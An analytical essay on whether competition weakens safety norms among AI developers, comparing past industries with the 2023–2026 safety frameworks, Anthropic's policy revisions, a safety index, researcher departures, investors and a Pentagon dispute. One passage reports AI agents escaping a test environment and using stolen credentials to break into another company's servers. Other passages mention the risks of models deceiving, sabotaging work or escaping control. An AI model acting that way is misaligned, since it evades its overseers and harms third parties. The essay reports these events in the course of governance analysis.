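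The norm also held under competition. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, which promised both fame and a large market. A Harvard team took its experiment to a military laboratory in England because it needed a more secure facility than it had at home. The winning team, which worked with the new company Genentech, built the gene from chemicals, and the rules barely restricted synthetic DNA. No team had to break the rules to win, but the rules slowed the winning team less than they slowed its competitors.

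Genentech also shows that the norm was weakest for companies without NIH grants, which the NIH could only ask to comply. Many did, but their compliance was only briefly tested under the full rules, because the NIH started to relax them in 1979 as the experiments came to look safer than scientists had feared. Companies already dominate frontier AI, the kind of situation Berg warned about in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that scientists at public institutions should start work on rules as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

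### Testing the cases against the theory

| Norm | Shared fate | Who could see carelessness | Penalty | New rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operation of nuclear plants | Strong | Inspectors from other companies, then every chief executive | Higher premiums, dismissal, shutdown | Few, and all needed a licence | Better record, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care | Strong | Mainly the company itself, with auditors from 2005 | Almost none | Could stay outside | Fewer accidents, no less pollution |
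| Safe design of airliners | Strong | The regulator, partly through the maker's own staff | No sale without approval, heavy losses after a crash | Rare, and all needed approval | Large long-term gains, one grave failure |
| Precautions with recombinant DNA | Moderate, through fear of restrictive laws | Colleagues, once results appeared | Loss of grants | Companies outside the grant rules | Kept until the NIH relaxed them |

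Shared fate helps to explain why organisations create a norm, but not why they keep it. Chemical companies had as much reason as nuclear companies to protect their industry's reputation, but many did little after joining the programme.

Visibility and punishment account for more of the difference, and both are needed. INPO knew of the problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years but could not stop them, while the FAA could have stopped the 737 MAX but its officials did not fully understand the new software. Offshore oil provides a cleaner comparison, because many of the same companies drill on both sides of the Atlantic. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed this to the cultures and regulatory systems in which companies worked, rather than to the business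 itself.

New rivals did little to weaken safety norms in industries they needed permission to enter. A new reactor operator needs a licence, and its insurer expects it to join INPO. A new chemical company could stay out of Responsible Care, although companies outside the programme improved faster than its members. New companies therefore threaten a norm mainly when it restrains those that follow it and newcomers can attract business by ignoring it.

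### Weaker races and forgotten failures

None of these industries was racing for a prize that only one competitor could win. A power company loses nothing when another company's reactor runs well, and Boeing and Airbus can both stay in business for decades. Higher insurance premiums might do little to restrain an AI company that believes it is close to a decisive lead, as the race models of Han and colleagues suggest, but the power to stop a release would still matter. The insulin contest, where precautions held, and the 737 MAX, where they failed, came closest to a race. The insulin teams could comply and still hope to win, while Boeing's managers thought a more careful choice would lose them the market.

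These cases may also be a biased sample, because people write books about INPO and forget programmes that collapsed. A programme can also survive without working. Responsible Care operated in 53 countries by 2011, although the best American evidence suggests that it did not reduce pollution. A fair test would follow every such programme from its founding. The closest source here is a literature review by Vidovic and colleagues on voluntary pollution programmes in the United States. It cites five studies that found the programmes worked and six that found they did not help or did harm.

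In three failures that the Deepwater Horizon commission collected, the government had relied on companies to set or police their own standards, with too little independent power to correct them. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the agency's chairman called "fundamentally flawed" four years later. Electricity companies persuaded regulators to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards while lobbying for the industry, and the government adopted many of them as regulations. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

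## What has happened to AI developers' safety commitments since 2023?

AI developers wrote their own safety standards before most governments required any. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, the deadline for commitments made at the Seoul summit. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had frameworks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. These were Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and the twelve companies that METR compared in December 2025.

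Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Rivals can easily see and copy a published document, so under the theory this practice should spread widely. Yet four of the nine leading developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had no framework in mid-2026: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France.

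### Which parts became law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Williams and Freund, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal obligations, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet them.

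These laws made the less demanding parts of the frameworks mandatory. SB 53 lets each company decide which test results would make it hold back a model, and a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law therefore penalises developers for breaking commitments but not for making modest ones, which gives them a reason to promise less or to write vaguely.

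A dispute in February 2026 arose from vague wording of this kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

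### Anthropic's promise before and after version 3.0

Until early 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous capability and the safeguards were not ready. It called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

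Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it greatly widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

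On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards are not ready, with the exception for careless rivals | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests | The same safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
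| Theft of model weights by states | A stronger security standard for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a much higher threshold |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger |

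Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but gave up promises about the more demanding ones it would need later. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that even the existing ASL-3 protections had taken great effort and that the highest level of security was not currently possible.

The main addition is the Risk Reports, which cover every model Anthropic has released and some that only its staff use. They must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has to acknowledge a serious danger even if rivals' models pose it too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 60 pages on models that might work against the company's intentions. Those pages list ways the analysis could be wrong and include a review of the analysis by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

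Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model above the new research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust that elects most of its board requests a review. The policy rules out reviewers whose income and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. That should reduce reviewers' incentive to be lenient to keep clients, although Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

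Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and it has met some of them. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

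Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

### A promise that depends on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets out what the company will do in three situations.

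| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
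| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

This is a conditional strategy, in which a player's move depends on what others do. The first row resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team with a bigger lead chooses more safety. The second row is a form of reciprocity, and the third lets a good practice spread when it requires few resources.

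The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether any rival is. In those cases, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic expects a close race with a careless rival, since it gave that prospect as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The evidence that the second row requires is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. The chance of getting it about all four is only 41%. In the models of Han and colleagues, developers that reciprocate start out safe and give a new rival the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic's old policy similarly began with strong safeguards and would lower them only in response to others. Williams and Freund observe that under the new policy, Anthropic begins with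 weaker safeguards and adds to them if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the second row alone, each could wait for evidence about the rest, and none would have to delay.

The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have about doubled the pace of AI progress. The ability to help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not be enough by itself.

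### How other companies respond to careless rivals

Williams and colleagues compared the thirteen frameworks as they stood in October 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. At least six let a company take rivals' models into account when it decides how dangerous its own model is.

| Company | Date of the clause | Effect of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
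| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded that September | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critically dangerous only if the harm could not happen without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |
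| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards, subject to four conditions |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully written. To lower its safeguards, the company must confirm that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. The clauses at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead affect whether a model counts as dangerous, so a company could drop a precaution without announcing that it had lowered its standards.

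The reasoning behind these clauses is partly sound. Stronger safeguards on one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from another, but Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both.

An example shows how much the first of these assumptions matters. Suppose a careful company blocks 99% of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival blocks 50%. The 30% of would-be attackers who know about the rival's weakness use its model, and the rest use the careful company's. About 16% of dangerous requests then succeed. If the careful company starts blocking only 60%, it is still more protective than its rival, but 43% of dangerous requests now succeed.

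The argument is even weaker for other dangers. Bad medical advice harms more people if more companies' models give it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

A company may also misjudge its rivals, since it cannot see all their safeguards and has a commercial reason to think poorly of them. If it checks five careful rivals and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging each one careless, it has a 23% chance of making at least one such mistake, which is enough to justify lowering its own safeguards.

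Standards can also ratchet down without anyone making a mistake. In a sudden decline, one careless company lowers its standards and all the others treat that as permission to do the same. In a gradual one, each company makes changes that raise the total risk only slightly. If six companies each raise it by 5% of its current level twice a year, the 36 increases over three years turn an annual risk of 1% into 5.8%.

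A fixed point of comparison would prevent the gradual decline. Anthropic's current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses one, giving a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Fear of lawsuits may also restrain companies, because a developer that guarded against a danger and then removed the safeguard would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

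Regulators have not settled whether a developer may justify weaker safeguards by pointing to other developers' models. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU code seems to allow this for security when the other models are ones anyone can download, but is less clear about other safeguards. They doubt an airline could persuade its regulator that it needs fewer precautions because a competitor has killed more passengers.

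### What the 2026 safety index found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered, to gather evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. The experts used absolute standards, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and kept their individual grades confidential. A company's overall score is its average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

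| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Preparation for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

No developer scored above a C+ overall. Meta's grade rose from the previous edition of the index, while the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. These changes may partly reflect changes to the index itself, which added a panel member and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

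The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is hard to accept as a claim about version 3.0, because Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had adopted their competitor clauses a year or so earlier. If Anthropic set the example, it more likely did so with its wider exception of October 2024, though the companies may all have been responding to the same pressure.

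The index also reports that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost government business over them. The panel still criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model in that attack, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

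The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do. The institute could not verify most claims, and it left out the protection of model weights because companies reveal so little about it. A few indicators also reward agreement or cooperation with the institute's own work, such as answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

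### Honesty or a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that once Anthropic believed rivals would not match its safeguards, it had three choices: keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to describe its own contribution to the danger as small; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

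Critics can answer that a promise to pause is worth having because breaking it would hurt the developer. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to intervene. Williams and Freund concede that a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable danger and defends the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and that it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can work.

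Both readings seem partly right. The old promise had become a misleading forecast of what Anthropic would do, so withdrawing it was honest. But the promise also still made a pause somewhat more likely, and a candid explanation does not replace that effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the exception already gave Anthropic a way to avoid pausing, and Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause.

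### Which norms spread and which eroded

The costs and visibility in this table are rough judgements.

| Norm | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders see it? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Yes | Spread to about a dozen companies, then became law in California |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Partly | Persists at the leading companies, with little independent checking |
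| Block help with biological weapons | Moderate | Partly, by trying to get around the safeguards | Anthropic kept it unconditionally |
| Refuse military customers | High | Often | Eroded at four companies, with narrower limits at Anthropic |
| Secure models against theft by states | Very high | Hardly | At Anthropic, became a recommendation |
| Pause alone if safeguards are not ready | Very high | Only when the occasion arises | Eroded at four companies |
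| Let test results decide a release | High | Hardly | Survives partly in name |

Cost explains this pattern better than visibility does. Developers' refusal to serve military customers was fairly easy to see, but it weakened anyway. Developers benefit greatly from protection against theft, so competition should favour it, but IFP estimates that security against the most capable states may cost tens of billions of dollars.

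Blocking models from helping with biological weapons fits the theory less well. Almost all of the benefit goes to outsiders, so competition should weaken this precaution. It may have lasted because it costs less to maintain than it did to build, or because a developer would suffer badly if investigators traced an attack to its model.

The norm that test results should decide whether a model is released comes closest to surviving in name only. The panel found no procedure at xAI that links dangerous test results to release decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outsiders tested a model before its release, even though its staff had already been exposed to any dangers the tests were meant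 to find.

### How much of the retreat did competition cause?

Anthropic itself blames competition for version 3.0. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic was also growing extremely fast at the time. Under selection, careful companies would have lost ground before others abandoned the norm. Anthropic gave up a promise while it was succeeding because it expected to lose ground later, so version 3.0 looks like a result of foresight rather than selection.

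A company's own explanation deserves some caution, since blaming rivals makes a retreat look forced. There is also good evidence for a different cause, the difficulty of measuring the thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic revised the replacement in April and again in July, when it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

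Some changes probably had little to do with rivals. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made teams test often when they should have been improving the tests. The longer interval also saves money, so commercial pressure may have played some part.

A company that is unsure how dangerous its model is could respond by taking more precautions, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why a company becomes less careful. Anthropic took more precautions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the model required them. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the dangers in question did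 not depend on such theft.

Anthropic's choice of precautions again seems to have depended on how much they would affect its ability to compete. When it was unsure about a threshold, it adopted precautions that let it keep competing, such as the ASL-3 safeguards and extra reports. It turned the precautions that might have stopped it from competing into recommendations for everyone. A company under competitive pressure finds it easier to conclude that it has not crossed a threshold if nobody can say exactly where the threshold is.

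A company can also act more cautiously than it has promised to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

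## Do workers, customers, investors and governments reward safer developers?

Whether Anthropic loses by postponing its next model depends partly on how other people respond. Researchers may prefer to work there, customers may switch to a rival, investors may sell their shares, and governments may favour or punish the company as a supplier. These groups influence which developers grow, so what they reward determines whether selection favours safer developers.

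In the earlier illustration, a precaution that a whole company takes helps it outgrow careless rivals if θb > c, where θb is the benefit the company keeps and c is the cost. Suppose outsiders also reward careful companies with extra growth, r. The condition then becomes:

θb + r > c

A precaution against a worldwide catastrophe, for which θ is close to zero, can survive competition if r is greater than c. If outsiders punish developers for taking the precaution, r is negative, and competition erodes the precaution faster.

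### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that one careful company can raise the standards of its whole industry. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks can help the public oversee AI. He says responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the race to the bottom, which he accepts is real.

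The essay's most specific evidence comes from hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

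When a safety practice helps a company recruit researchers, competition for talent selects for it, and rivals copy it because they can see that it works. In Boyd and Richerson's model of copying between groups, neighbours have to identify what made a group successful, which is often difficult. Recruits who explain why they chose the company give its rivals that information.

Recruitment alone can justify a safety practice only if the recruits are worth more than the practice costs. Suppose a practice costs a company $10 million a year and attracts 20 researchers, each worth $1 million a year more than the next-best candidate. The company gains $20 million a year, twice what it spends. The same 20 researchers would not justify a delay that cost Anthropic 1% of its first-half revenue, or about $163 million. Once every company has adopted a practice, none gains recruits from it, but a company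 that dropped it would lose recruits, so competition for researchers also helps to preserve the norm.

A few people may have much more influence. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. If one engineer is worth $100 million to a company, two who insist on a practice could be worth more than the $163 million loss. But such offers also give engineers a strong financial reason to choose a rival. Anthropic presumably hears from candidates who turned it down for better pay, just as rivals hear from those who chose Anthropic for X.

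### What the critics say

Leading by example can also make rivals hurry. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while also racing to the top on safety standards, and encourages others to do both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that a leader can do more to raise others' standards. He also accepts that the strategy works to some extent from behind, so, as Mowshowitz points out, a company could set an example from second place while speeding up the field less.

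Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about X, leading a rival to overestimate how much it matters. If 30 recruits name X but only 10 would have gone elsewhere without it, the rival overestimates its value threefold. Mowshowitz expects the effects to be good in most cases. But a norm based on a mistake is fragile, because a company may drop X once it learns how few recruits care about it.

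Rivals may also copy only the safety measures that are easy to adopt or easy for outsiders to see. Safety frameworks spread to about a dozen companies while promises to pause weakened, which fits this. The reward for looking careful may also be too small to offset the growth a company loses by being careful. Suppose outsiders add 0.15 to the growth of every company that looks careful, and a precaution lowers growth by 0.1. If outsiders can always tell which companies take the precaution, taking it raises growth by 0.05 overall. If they recognise 90% of careful companies but also mistake 60% of careless ones for careful, taking the precaution raises the expected reward by only 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is less than the 0.1 the company loses.

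There is little independent evidence for the race to the top. Amodei benefits if people believe the hiring story, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The spread of frameworks fits the argument, but governments also asked for them. Hiring records could be a better test if they show whether rivals adopted a practice soon after losing candidates over it. The evidence that leading speeds up the race is also mostly testimony, though Amodei's admission is more credible because it counts against Anthropic's strategy. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so it is impossible to say which is larger.

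### Researchers who resign

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 Coxon resigned and left the industry, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

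Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before gaining the right to keep any of the company's shares. Giving up the shares makes the warning more credible, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to keep up with competitors. The warning was a forecast about competition from someone who knows the companies well: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon also said that what can feel like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helps people justify pushing ahead.

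Resignations can make companies less careful if the most worried people are the ones who leave. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, half of them careful. If 20 careful employees move from one to the other, the careful share becomes 38% at the company they left and 58% at the one they joined. The overall share stays at 50%, but the companies now differ, which makes selection between them possible. If the 20 leave the industry instead, the overall careful share falls to 44% and no company gains from having been careful.

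The number of resignations is a poor measure of how many researchers are worried, because some who share Coxon's fears stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some researchers may stay because they would give up shares by leaving early. Mills notes that researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably kept their shares.

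### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also choose their workers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

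The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

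Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can sincerely enforce a confidentiality rule that also discourages useful contact with outsiders. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared. But the dismissals could weaken safety norms even if OpenAI's account is correct. Researchers who talk to evaluators and other companies help expose careless behaviour and spread good practices between developers. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

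Some workers reward safety, or at least a reputation for it. Coxon gave up money over safety, which is good evidence about one person's motives. The evidence that workers' preferences change what companies do is weaker and comes mainly from Amodei. Meanwhile, high pay and valuable shares attract staff to whichever companies are growing fastest.

### Do customers care?

Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers than about recruits, saying only that a similar effect occurs "sometimes". The effect is plausible for precautions that protect the customers themselves, but less so for those that mainly protect other people.

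Security incidents offer a rough test of whether customers punish carelessness. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If many customers had left over this, OpenAI should have lost ground in the following months, but accounts differ on whether it did. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter, while Karpf, writing in mid-September, thought Anthropic was winning.

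Given these opinions, customers probably did not leave in large numbers, but a smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed. Customers who wanted a safer supplier may have had few alternatives, since Coxon spoke of many recent cyber incidents across the leading developers. Better evidence would come from contracts in which customers pay more for independent safety tests, or from customers' spending before and after an incident that affected only one developer.

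For now, customers appear to reward capability and the kinds of safety that protect customers themselves. The evidence is weak, especially on whether they would pay to protect other people.

### Investors who cannot outvote the founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a share structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of shares, the most important of which follow.

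| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

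If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. Anthropic told investors that when most do agree, holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders.

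凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes two further protections. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which protects its directors from lawsuits by investors over safety decisions that lowered their returns. The trust also elects four directors and the founders three, so neither shareholders nor the founders can choose a majority of the board. For one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice and let Anthropic's staff decide by vote.

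The structure makes it easier for managers to accept a loss for safety, as with the six-week delay Anthropic announced in the month it went public. But founder control protects whatever the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta, which scored half as much as Anthropic in the 2026 safety index. The trust is the more distinctive safeguard because its special share gives it no financial reason to prefer growth.

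Investors who can't outvote a company's founders can still influence it. They can refuse to buy new shares, and a low share price makes it harder to attract staff by offering them shares. Anthropic is likely to need patient investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, almost 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. Revenue is growing fast, so the leases may take less time than that to pay for, but they give managers a strong reason to keep revenue growing.

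In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out taking the company public that year, saying it had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how industry and governments could work together. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that market conditions were not the reason.

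A private company avoids some pressure from the stock market, but it still has to satisfy its existing investors. Altman's explanation may be sincere, but outsiders cannot check it. He gave it four days after Coxon resigned, and *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that fears of AI catastrophe had been growing for several days by then. Public alarm may therefore have influenced the decision, or at least how Altman described it. Karpf makes the opposite criticism of Amodei, whose concern about AI he considers genuine but too weak to delay Anthropic's flotation.

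Investors have been willing to buy shares in a company whose directors may put safety first, at least while it is growing extremely fast, but this doesn't show that they value safety. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after going public. This may be because founders of promising companies can demand more control. Investors therefore seem to reward expected growth and tolerate safety commitments, but the evidence is indirect, because a share price reflects everything they think about a company.

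### The Defense Department dispute

The American military is the clearest example of a customer punishing a developer for its restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

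Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. That same day Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but on 26 February it refused Hegseth's terms. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

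Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had based it on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company.

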